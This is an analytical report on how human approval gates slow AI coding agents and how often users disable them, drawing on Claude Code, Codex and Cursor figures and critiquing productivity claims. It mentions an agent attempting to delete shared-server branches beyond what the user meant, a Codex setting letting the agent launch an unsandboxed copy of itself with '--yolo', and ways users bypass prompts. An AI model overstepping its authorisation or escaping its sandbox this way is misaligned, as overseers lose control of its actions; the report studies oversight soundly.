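# How much human approval slows AI agents, and how often users switch it off: evidence from 2024 to 2026

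## What an approval gate is and how its cost can be measured

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks. The user describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a fault in a login page, and the agent reads files, runs commands, edits code and runs tests, using the results to choose each next step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Stack Overflow survey in which 31% of developers reported using agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

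An approval gate is a point where an agent cannot continue until a person approves. It exists because a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a password. Its cost includes both the time a person spends on the decision and the time the agent spends waiting for an answer, and the two can differ by a large factor.

### Where people approve

The smallest gate covers a single action. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, this is a permission prompt, a mid-task request to approve one command or one edit. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the default at the time as deliberately conservative. Every file write and shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) needed approval, so a user could not start a large task and walk away.

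Users can reduce or remove these prompts. An allow-rule is a saved setting that approves a class of actions in advance. A setting for accepting edits lets the agent create and change files in the working folder without asking, but many other commands still prompt the user. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, checks actions before they run and decides in the user's place. In bypass mode, the agent acts without permission prompts except in a few cases, such as dangerous deletions. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode unless the user or the organisation has chosen otherwise. The number of prompts per session therefore depends on the version as well as the user.

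A gate can also apply to a plan. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and edits normally stay blocked until the user approves it. The user can then let auto mode handle the later actions, review each edit manually, or send the agent back to planning. Approving a plan may therefore replace dozens of later prompts or be an additional step before them.

Finished work usually has to pass an approval gate too. It takes the form of a pull request (PR), a proposed change to a shared code base that colleagues review before somebody merges it (adds it to the shared code). The reviewer can compare the old and new code line by line and come back to it later, whereas someone answering a permission prompt has to predict the effect of an action that has not happened yet and may leave no trace in the code.

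How carefully people review at one gate is a poor guide to how carefully they review at another. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. Of those who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61% also said they often approve at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other respondents, 67% said so, a difference that chance could easily explain. The answers are self-reported, the sample does not represent developers in general, and quickly approving a familiar, harmless command can be sensible. Still, a company can infer little about how carefully its developers answer permission prompts from how strict its pull-request review is.

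### From first commit to merge

A commit is a saved set of changes. A pull request's author makes one or more commits, opens the request, waits for a reviewer, answers comments, perhaps adds more commits, and gets an approval. Someone then merges the change or closes the request without merging it. Release to customers comes later, sometimes much later.

In an invented example, an author makes the first commit at 9:00 on Monday and opens the pull request at 15:00. A colleague leaves the first comment at 11:00 on Tuesday, and the change merges at 16:00 that day. The usual measures, in clock hours including nights, are as follows.

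| Measure | Starts at | Ends at | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding time | first commit | opening of the pull request | 6 hours |
| Pickup time | opening of the pull request | start of the first review | 20 hours |
| Review lead | first human review | merge or closure | 5 hours |
| Cycle time | first commit | merge or closure | 31 hours |

The definitions of review lead and cycle time come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of one software company. Other sources define these terms differently. LinearB, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, measures cycle time through to release. If the change in the example reached customers at 10:00 on Wednesday, its cycle time would be 49 hours by LinearB's definition and 31 hours by the study's.

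Measured review time also depends on whether bot comments count and how unreviewed pull requests are recorded. Bots produced about 38% of the review records in the data of He and colleagues, so measuring the time to the first comment of any kind would often measure how fast a bot responds. He and colleagues start the review at the first review or comment by a human other than the author. LinearB records a review time of zero for pull requests that nobody reviews, while Apache DevLake, an open-source measuring tool, leaves their pickup and review times empty, according to its documentation page *PR Cycle Time*. Under LinearB's rule, the average review time can fall simply because more changes skip review.

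An approval without a written comment distorts the split between waiting and reviewing. If a colleague reads a change for an hour and then approves it without commenting, the approval is the first event the system records. LinearB therefore counts the hour of reading as pickup time and starts the review lead only after the reading is over, so neither figure measures how long a person looked at the code.

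### Attention, idle time and the queue

Engineers studying remote control of drones distinguished the same delays years earlier. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) considers one operator in charge of several unmanned vehicles. A vehicle may wait while the operator deals with it, while the operator is busy with another vehicle, or while the operator has not noticed that it needs help. For coding agents, the corresponding delays are the time a reviewer spends attending to an approval, the queue that forms when several agents or authors share one reviewer, and the idle time before anyone notices the request.

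Permission prompts can wait unnoticed for much longer than the user spends answering them. In an invented example, a task contains 30 minutes of agent work and 40 prompts, and each prompt waits 60 seconds before the user notices it and then needs 10 seconds of attention. The waiting adds up to 40 minutes and the attention to 6 minutes 40 seconds. The whole task takes 76 minutes 40 seconds, about two and a half times as long as it would without prompts.

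To reduce the delay, it helps to know how much of it passes before the user notices a prompt and how much the user spends dealing with it. Halving the attention per prompt to 5 seconds would save 3 minutes 20 seconds. An alert sound that halved the wait before the user noticed would save 20 minutes, and removing half of the prompts would save a little over 23. A log that records only when each prompt appeared and when the user answered would show 70 seconds per prompt, which is not enough information to compare these remedies.

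The real loss from the 40 minutes depends on what the user does meanwhile. A developer who writes other code in the gaps loses less than one who only waits, though switching between tasks also takes time. Many users fill the gaps by running several agents at once. In drone research, the number of machines one person can handle is called fan-out, and it equals the time a machine can run unattended divided by the time each intervention takes, plus one. In the invented example, an agent runs for 45 seconds between prompts and needs 10 seconds of attention, so one person could in theory look after 5.5 agents if every prompt were answered instantly. Nehme and Cummings add the waiting times to the intervention time, and with 60 seconds of waiting the result falls to about 1.6.

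*Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) used a simulation to predict how many drones one operator can supervise. Including the time drones spend waiting for the operator cut the predicted number by up to 67%. The main source of delay was operators failing to notice that a drone needed attention, which lowered capacity by 36% even in a highly automated system where operators step in only for exceptions. The drone simulation gives no estimate for coding agents, but it is a good reason to look at unnoticed prompts before reading speed.

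The queue behaves differently, because it grows out of proportion to the work. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, has a very short formula for the simplest case:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

In MIT OpenCourseWare's version of the formula, the time includes both the wait and the service, which here means the review. In a second invented example, a reviewer can handle 10 pull requests a day. The table gives the averages for different numbers of new pull requests.

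| Arrivals per day | Time in the system | Waiting alone | Pull requests in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.25 day | 0.15 day | 1.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 day | 0.4 day | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 0.9 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 1.9 days | 19 |

When arrivals rise by half, from 6 to 9 a day, the time in the system rises from a quarter of a day to a full day, even though each review still takes a tenth of a day on average. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the backlog keeps growing and there is no stable average time. A tool that helps authors write somewhat faster can therefore delay a team a great deal if its reviewers were already close to their limit, but hardly at all if they had time to spare.

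The short formula assumes a single reviewer, requests that arrive at random and independently of each other, and one particular spread of review lengths. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general one in which the average wait is the product of three factors:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × average service time

Here ρ (rho) is the share of the reviewer's capacity in use, and c² measures how much job lengths vary. The short formula is the case where c² equals 1, and with 9 arrivals a day the result is again 0.9 day.

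Because of the middle factor, AI can shorten the average job and still lengthen the wait. An AI draft may need only a brief check, but an occasional missed error takes hours to repair. If the average job at 9 arrivals a day gets 10% shorter while c² rises from 1 to 5, the wait increases from 0.9 to about 1.15 days. These numbers are also invented, but Bartolucci and Vivo derive the effect mathematically and call it the variance wedge.

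In their model, the other drafts wait while a reviewer checks one, so a reviewer under pressure does best to check fewer drafts and to check them less thoroughly. A busy gate therefore leads to weaker checking as well as delays. If a company's review times stay flat while its output doubles, its reviewers may have coped or may have stopped looking closely, and review times alone are not enough to tell which happened.

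### Why the cost is hard to isolate

Comparing people who work under an approval gate with people who do not can give a misleading estimate of how much the gate slows work, because users mostly choose their own settings. Differences that come from who chose to be in each group are called selection effects, and they are large in this field. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI tools early were already producing far more pull requests than other developers before they adopted them. Their lead was nearly two standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). A simple comparison would have attributed that lead to the tools.

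People also tend to let agents work without approval on tasks where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot, so work without gates may finish sooner because it was easier to begin with. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% of respondents gave agents high autonomy in testing and 51% in documentation, against 39% in security and compliance and 34% in planning. But differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in the autonomy ratings, and differences between activities for only 2.1%. Most of the remaining variation is unexplained, and some of it may come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same type.

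A randomised trial removes this problem by assigning participants to conditions at random, for instance giving some developers permission prompts and others auto mode. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and tasks, so a clear difference in results comes from the condition. The randomised trials that He and colleagues review compare work with an AI tool against work without one. They provide evidence about the burden of checking, but they do not compare work with and without an approval gate.

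Without a randomised experiment, researchers can compare each person's output before and after a change in approval settings. But other changes in the same months, such as better models or a company-wide push for output, can also affect the result. A difference-in-differences comparison accounts for this by subtracting the change in a group that kept its settings. In an invented example, developers who turn off their prompts go from 20 to 26 pull requests a month, while colleagues who keep theirs go from 10 to 12. The estimated effect is the first group's gain of 6 minus the second group's gain of 2, or 4 pull requests a month. The groups can start from different levels, but the method assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if nobody had turned off the prompts, which is known as the parallel trends assumption.

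An event study can partly test that assumption. Researchers align people by the month they switched and estimate the outcome for each month before and after. A jump after a flat period is consistent with a real effect, but if the outcome was already rising before the switch, the increase may have another cause. The test cannot detect a change of habits that begins in the same month as the switch, for example when a developer adopts a tool and immediately starts working longer hours.

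People also switch at different times. If the effect grows with use, those who switched early are still improving when the next group switches, so using them as the comparison makes the newcomers' gains look too small. He et al. therefore repeat their analysis with methods that compare each developer only with colleagues who have not yet switched.

Even a well-designed study can mislead if it measures output poorly. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company in that study set a goal of doubling productivity, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. Developers could then raise their numbers by splitting one change into three. The officer and his colleagues checked for this by looking at the size of pull requests, the kind of work in them and the timing of the increase. Even if nobody splits changes to raise the count, it leaves out design work, meetings and the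 training of colleagues.

The gate can also change during measurement. If reviewers become more lenient or hand the work to bots, the share of pull requests that merge stays high regardless of code quality. So He and colleagues also track how often developers undo a merged change and how often a fix follows within one or two weeks. These measures can reveal a sudden drop in quality, but they miss defects that nobody has found yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

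## How Claude Code users answer permission prompts, and how many switch them off

Until mid-August 2026, new Claude Code sessions normally started with permission prompts on. Most of the usage figures below are from before then, so anyone who worked without prompts had changed a setting or answered an earlier prompt in a way that stopped later ones.

According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, the agent by default didn't need approval to read or search files, or to run any of a fixed list of commands that only display information, such as the contents of a folder.

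Anthropic's current documentation shows a typical prompt, in which the agent wants to run a project's tests. The prompt displays a short description, the command `npm test` and up to four answers. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop being asked about commands that begin with `npm test`, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. If the user gives a reason for refusing, the agent takes it into account and continues. Otherwise, the agent normally stops until the user writes something, so refusing takes more effort than approving.

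When a user answers "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves an allow-rule that applies to every later session in the same repository, so one click can remove hundreds of prompts. For file edits, the same answer lasts only until the session ends.

Rules saved from a prompt cover only what the prompt showed, but users can write much broader ones by hand. The rule `Bash(python:*)` approves every command that starts with `python`. A Python program can delete files, send data over the internet or start other programs, so this rule approves nearly anything the agent can write as a script.

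Bypass mode skips permission prompts without needing any rules. Users can start it with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, and Anthropic advises using it only inside an isolated environment, such as a virtual machine, where the agent cannot damage anything outside. A sandbox, which uses the operating system to restrict what commands can reach, is a safer way to avoid prompts. But in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, John Hughes writes that users have to configure the sandbox for each new capability, while bypass mode needs no upkeep. That makes bypass mode the fastest way to stop the prompts, although it offers the least protection.

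### Experienced users and sessions without approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provided the first large set of figures on how Claude Code users answer permission prompts and how many switch them off. The researchers used software that counts patterns in usage records without letting them read individual sessions. For the approval figures, they took interactive Claude Code sessions from people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and sorted them by the user's number of previous sessions.

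Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of their sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, stopping it while it was working in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.

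Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. On this reading, people who switch off the prompts are still paying attention.

Most turns are short enough to watch in full, with a median length of about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat while the number of users doubled. Few people are likely to watch a 45-minute turn from beginning to end.

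Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, based on Claude Code records from customers of an engineering-analytics company, reports a median turn length of 1 minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. The median is not very informative because the formula counts even a turn of a few seconds as 1 minute. The long turns include idle time, so they can contain very little unsupervised work. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests to finish.

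### Did people change, or did some of them leave?

The increase from 20% to 40% does not prove that individual users changed their habits. Someone who signed up on 19 September, the first possible day, would have had to average nearly five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's publication on 18 February, 152 days later. Most people who try a coding agent never use it that much, and those who do may have wanted fewer prompts from the start.

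The average share of sessions run without approval could double even if no user changed their behavior. In an invented example, 60 of 90 new users are casual users who let the agent run without approval in 10% of their sessions, and the other 30 are heavy users who do so in 40%. If everyone has the same number of sessions at first, the average is 20%. If the casual users have all left by the 750th session, the average is then 40%.

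That extreme case is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because under the old default new users got prompts unless they turned them off, and many need time to find the settings. Anthropic says part of the increase may come from users adjusting the product to preferences they already had. Probably some users changed and some left, in unknown proportions. Separating the two effects would require looking at the first 50 sessions of the people who reached 750, but the published curves pool everyone still active at each level of experience.

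The increase in interruptions has the same problem and others. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. If their turns are also longer, they have more time to interrupt each one, and the rate per minute may not have risen. The users who interrupt more also may not be the ones who switched off their prompts. Comparing the same users' interruptions in sessions with and without prompts would give better evidence that they switch from approving actions to watching the agent.

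By contrast, Anthropic reports that among its own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. These figures cover a whole workforce over a period when the models also improved, so they don't contradict the 5% and 9%. But they are a reason to doubt that practice with an agent generally makes people step in more.

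Even if the switch to watching is real, interruptions serve a different purpose from permission prompts. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The largest group, 32%, supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervene because the agent has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it is about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching is a good way to keep an agent on course but a poor way to prevent a deletion that takes half a second, because the files are gone before the user can react.

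Human involvement also seems to fall as tasks get harder. Anthropic studied actions taken through its public API, which other companies use to build agents, and found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Approving each step is less practical on a complex task, which may need hundreds of steps.

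### How many users have allow-rules or use bypass mode

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, has the most detailed figures on settings. Anthropic was arguing that manual prompts worked badly and that its classifier should replace them, so it had an interest in figures that make the prompts look ineffective. The percentages also have different denominators, so they are easy to confuse.

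| Figure | What it is a share of | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 97% approved | permission prompts | the period covered |
| 39% rejected | plans presented for approval | whether each revision counts as a new plan |
| 49.5% with a hand-made shell allow-rule | active command-line users, June 2026 | how recently a user must have been active |
| 62% who have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" for shell commands | users | which users, and over what period |
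| 25% started in bypass mode | interactive sessions | the period, and how many people these sessions belong to |

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users have a hand-written allow rule, that 5% allow any shell command, and that another 43% have rules for interpreters, programs such as Python that run whatever script they receive. Judging by the wording, these seem to be shares of all active command-line users. In that case, nearly everyone with a hand-written rule has one that lets almost anything through. If the 5% and 43% are instead shares of the people with a hand-written rule, about 24% of active users have such a broad rule. Either way, many users who still appear to work with prompts have exempted the commands that can do the most damage. The share with a hand-written rule was also growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

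It is safer to read the 62% as the share of users who have removed at least some shell prompts, not the share who turned them all off. It includes both people who clicked "don't ask again" once for a harmless test command and people who run every session in bypass mode, and Anthropic does not report the two groups separately.

The 25% figure covers only bypass mode, but it is a share of sessions, so frequent users count for more. Suppose 10 of 100 users each start 30 sessions a week, all in bypass mode, and the other 90 each start 10 a week with prompts. Bypass mode then accounts for 300 of 1,200 sessions, or 25%, although only 10% of users chose it. If heavy users start bypass sessions more often than others do, as we would expect from the February study, the share of users is below 25%. It could also be higher if many people use the mode occasionally.

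Some of these sessions run in the isolated environments for which Anthropic recommends the mode, which limit the damage a bad command can do. The August figures do not separate them from sessions on a developer's own computer with access to company passwords.

The 25% also measures something different from the 20% to 40% from February. The earlier study counted sessions that ran without any manual approval, while the later one counted sessions that began in one particular mode, and users can change modes mid-session. The two figures therefore don't show whether the use of bypass mode rose or fell.

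### What a 97% approval rate can and cannot tell

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It did not state the period covered or the number of prompts. The figure in August was 97%. If both counts used the same method, the refusal rate fell from 7% to 3%.

Allow-rules are unlikely to explain the fall in the rejection rate. A user who saves a rule for routine commands no longer sees prompts for them, so the remaining prompts should be for more doubtful commands, which users should approve less often. Better models may have proposed fewer bad commands, the more cautious users may have moved to auto mode and left the count, or users may have become less careful. The two percentages are consistent with all three explanations.

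An approval rate as high as 97% could mean that many users approve by reflex, as Anthropic argues, or that users read the prompts and find almost nothing to refuse. Suppose that 1,000 prompts include 5 dangerous commands and 25 that are harmless but unwanted, for instance because they install something the project doesn't need. A user who reads every prompt and refuses those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as a user who reads nothing and refuses 30 at random, but the second user stops on average only 0.15 of the 5 dangerous commands.

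*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent at OpenAI that reviews requests from Codex, the company's coding agent, to act outside its sandbox. In an internal snapshot, which the paper describes as illustrative, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. That is higher than the 97% approval rate of Claude Code's users, even though an automatic reviewer doesn't get tired or bored. The two products send different actions for approval, so the rates can't be used to rank the reviewers, but the comparison makes it hard to treat a 97% approval rate by itself as a sign of carelessness.

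Measuring attention requires knowing how many bad commands people catch, because most of the commands counted in the overall approval rate gave them no reason to refuse. One way to find out is to plant bad commands, as Anthropic did in a test with 1,053 paid testers.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also inconclusive. Anthropic presents it as a sign that users look at plans more closely than at single actions, and that may well be true. But the option that rejects a plan is worded "No, keep planning", according to Anthropic's documentation, and it lets the user tell the agent what to change, so a rejection is often a request for another draft. If every draft had a 39% chance of rejection and users kept going until they were satisfied, every plan would eventually be approved, after 1.64 drafts on average. A plan also contains many choices that a user can reasonably dislike, whereas a command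 to run the tests contains almost none.

I therefore think the difference between 3% and 39% is evidence that plans give people more to decide, but only weak evidence of how closely they read. Still, if users would approve almost every prompt anyway, most of the waiting slows the agent without changing what it does.

### What developers say about their own approvals

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people about how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. In total, 130 respondents (64%) said they often do so for at least one type. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, outside services or connected tools.

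The 64% is higher than the share for any single type of action because it counts everyone who named at least one of the seven. If the seven answers were unrelated, 81% of respondents would have named at least one, even at a rate of only 21% for each type. The actual figure is lower because the same people tend to approve several types of action without looking, while 36% don't often do so for any of the seven.

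Careful code reviewers were not clearly less likely than other respondents to often approve something without close review. Their odds of doing so were 0.77 times as high, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.42, so the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable difference in either direction. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line display of what changed, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

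Developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Of this group, 70% often did so for some type of action, against 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained when Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more incidents and approve more by habit. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to approve more without looking, and the survey found no sign that they compensated with other safeguards. Only 20% of respondents said they log or audit what their agents do.

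The sample should be treated with some caution because respondents could earn 6 dollars for a valid response, which attracts people and programs that are only after the money. The researchers received 583 submissions, 492 through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn, and 91 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. A first screening removed 122 submissions, including duplicates, failed attention checks and five from respondents that said they were bots or language models. The researchers then dropped 251 that took less than 13 minutes, all from the social media group, and 7 more after reading them individually.

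That leaves 35% of the submissions. The time limit accounted for most of the exclusions and may have removed some honest fast readers as well as fraudulent submissions. But the main estimates pointed in the same direction in both groups, and nobody on Prolific finished under the limit. Both facts make it less likely that the screening produced the results.

Wu and colleagues did not ask about allow-rules in their survey, so someone who had exempted all routine commands and someone who saw every prompt could give the same answer about very different prompts. Respondents also answered for all their agents together. Claude Code was the most common, used by 79.2% of respondents, but 91.1% used at least two agents, so the results do not describe Claude Code alone.

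### Other coding agents

Other companies have published far fewer figures. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex users get around approval in the same ways as Claude Code users. They approve commands without fully understanding them, write rules that are too broad, or switch to Full Access mode, where the sandbox no longer blocks anything. Within OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of users allow all commands that begin with `python`. The researchers don't give a percentage for this or for users in Full Access mode. They also found a settings file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the `--yolo` flag, which switches off approvals and the sandbox for that copy.

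Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, reports that agents in its sandbox stop 40% less often than agents outside it. That figure doesn't measure how many users had turned approvals off. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* reports that the company has seen overly broad allow-rules among its users too, such as rules for `zsh`, another shell, but doesn't say how many people have them. Wu and colleagues report approval habits for all respondents together, without separating out users of GitHub Copilot's agent mode, who made up 58.9% of the sample.

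Rates of bypass-mode use would in any case be hard to compare across products, because the defaults differ. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of 10,000 Codex actions stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval, so manual approval would have interrupted the user for only the other 7.2%. Cursor's *Run Modes* recommends a setting that also runs shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and sends other calls that aren't already allowed to a classifier. Claude Code users under the old default had to approve edits and most shell commands one by one, so they had more to gain from switching the prompts off.

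## What happened when an automatic check replaced the prompts

Anthropic has cut permission prompts in Claude Code in two ways, first with the sandbox and then with auto mode.

### From the sandbox to a new default

The sandbox appeared on 20 October 2025. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), the operating system stops commands, and any programs they start, from changing files outside the project folder or contacting unapproved internet addresses. The user sees a prompt only when a command tries to do either. An agent that an attacker had taken over could send out passwords if there were no network limit, and could break out of the sandbox to reach the network if there were no file limit.

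In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%. In the earlier invented example of 40 prompts that each delay the agent by 70 seconds, that would leave six or seven prompts and cut the total delay from about 47 minutes to about seven and a half. The saving would be smaller if the remaining prompts, which concern access to something new, took longer to answer. Anthropic didn't say how many people it counted or over what period, and it didn't report any effect on finished work.

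Auto mode followed on 24 March 2026 as a preview for the Team plan. An administrator had to approve its use, and it ran only on newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July. On 7 August it announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* on 14 August that the change had taken effect. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, though Claude Code might ask them once whether they wanted to switch.

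Enterprise customers, and companies that use Claude through the API or a cloud provider, kept manual approval as the default at first. Anthropic planned to switch them to auto mode within about a month, but in late September its *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as their default. By late November, Anthropic listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan and provider, starting with Claude Code version 2.1.283. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data, still start in manual mode, and any administrator can turn auto mode off.

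On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. Its published figures on auto mode all come from Claude Code, so they don't show how the change affects people who use the other apps.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules, then lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder, where version control makes edits easy to review. The classifier checks most of what remains, mainly shell commands and network access. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow-rules such as `Bash(python:*)`, so users who had such a rule get a check on commands that used to run without one.

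In the version Anthropic described in March, a fast filter gave only a yes-or-no answer and erred towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the model reviewed that action again, reasoning before it decided. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent's explanations therefore could not influence the decision, and hostile instructions on a web page could not reach the classifier directly.

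The classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, a stricter test than whether it would help with the task. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

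By default, the classifier also blocks releases to production (the live system that customers use), mass deletion in cloud storage, and force pushes, which overwrite a repository's shared history. According to Anthropic, it stops the agent from approving its own pull requests and from merging any that no human has approved. Auto mode removes the prompts during the work but still requires human approval before the finished change is merged.

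When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Companies cannot change these limits.

### What the automatic check costs

Each separate check sends part of the conversation to the classifier before the action can run. This takes time and uses extra tokens, the units of text by which AI companies measure and bill usage. Anthropic expected the effect on speed and cost to be small but published no measurements of either. Since 7 August it has not charged Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for the extra tokens. In late November, these tokens still counted towards usage on Enterprise and API accounts, except where Anthropic's servers ran the check as part of the agent's own requests.

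In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The fast filter alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5% of them. But the second check also raised the share of bad actions missed from 6.6% to 17% in a set of 52 real cases where the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

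After a wrong block, the agent usually has to retry once, which takes much less time than waiting for a person. If one in 250 harmless actions is wrongly blocked, an agent would take 5,000 harmless actions on average to reach the twenty blocks that bring the prompts back. But wrong blocks probably come in clusters, because they often happen when the classifier lacks information about a company's own systems. For example, if it doesn't recognise the company's storage, it may block every attempt to write there.

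*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that at one customer, Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a denial by auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks, but the 10% includes both justified and mistaken denials. If one in 250 harmless actions triggers a block, a session with 26 checked actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one mistaken denial, so false alarms alone could produce Gusto's figure. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, said that the blocks he had seen made sense. Somebody would have to read a sample of the denials and count the mistaken ones to find out how typical his experience is.

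### The claim of 25% more pull requests

In August, Anthropic reported that among customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, "auto mode users ship about 25% more PRs". It did not describe the comparison group, the period or the number of developers, or say whether "ship" meant opening pull requests or merging them.

If removing the prompts explained the whole difference, developers would have been losing a fifth of their working time to them before, or 1 hour 36 minutes of an eight-hour day. That is conceivable for a developer who waits for each prompt, but less so for one who does other work in the meantime.

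The gap could also exist even if auto mode had no effect. In a hypothetical example, heavy users of coding agents ship 30 pull requests a month and light users ship 20, whatever mode they use. If heavy users make up 75% of auto mode users and 20% of everyone else, the averages are 27.5 and 22, a 25% difference. Something like this is likely, because people who run agents all day have the most to gain from removing the prompts. In the study by He and colleagues, the early adopters of AI tools also started out ahead.

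The definition of a user can add to the problem. Suppose Anthropic counts everyone who tried auto mode at least once in a month, and developers have a 5% chance of trying it in each session. A developer with 10 sessions that month would have a 40% chance of being counted, and one with 40 sessions an 87% chance. Busy developers would be overrepresented among auto mode users only because they had more chances to try it.

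The preview rules also made the groups different. Administrators who approved auto mode early may have run software teams that were more enthusiastic about agents or had better automated tests. Auto mode also required a recent model, so the comparison group may have included people using older, weaker models, which would partly explain the group's lower output.

Other differences between the groups could hide part of a real gain. If the comparison group included people in bypass mode, who already worked without prompts, it would look more productive than a group that had prompts throughout.

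Auto mode replaces permission prompts with an automatic check, but according to Anthropic it also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. An agent that asks fewer questions may finish more pull requests even with the same number of permission prompts, and it may also build the wrong thing more often. So even a perfect comparison between auto mode and manual mode would measure the combined effect of both changes.

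Auto mode could still plausibly raise output, because agents need attention less often. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In the earlier invented example, an agent ran for 45 seconds between prompts, and one person could look after about 1.6 agents. With runs nine times as long and the same delay at each prompt, that number rises to 6.8. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, says he usually has three or four sessions open in auto mode. One agent he started at 10 p.m. worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests. But somebody still has to review those pull requests, and a count of what developers submit doesn't include that work.

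A randomised trial could settle the question. A company would assign some teams to manual prompts and others to auto mode, then compare merged pull requests per developer over several months and the number of changes that later had to be undone. Assigning whole teams is better than assigning individuals, because a developer who submits more work can slow down colleagues who share the same reviewers. A third set of teams could use auto mode without the nudge to keep working, to separate the effect of the nudge from the effect of removing the prompts.

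If output varies so much between developers that the standard deviation equals the average, the trial would need about 250 developers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% gain, and more if the company assigns whole teams to each group. Adjusting for each developer's earlier output would lower the number.

Anthropic's own rollout also offers a useful comparison. The default changed for the Team plan on 14 August but stayed the same for Enterprise until at least late September. Anthropic could compare how output changed among all developers on each plan, including those who overrode the default. Because developers would be grouped by plan, individual enthusiasm for auto mode would no longer distort the result. Enterprise and Team customers differ in other ways, so the comparison would be valid only if the two groups' output had moved in parallel before August.

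### What the prompts had been catching

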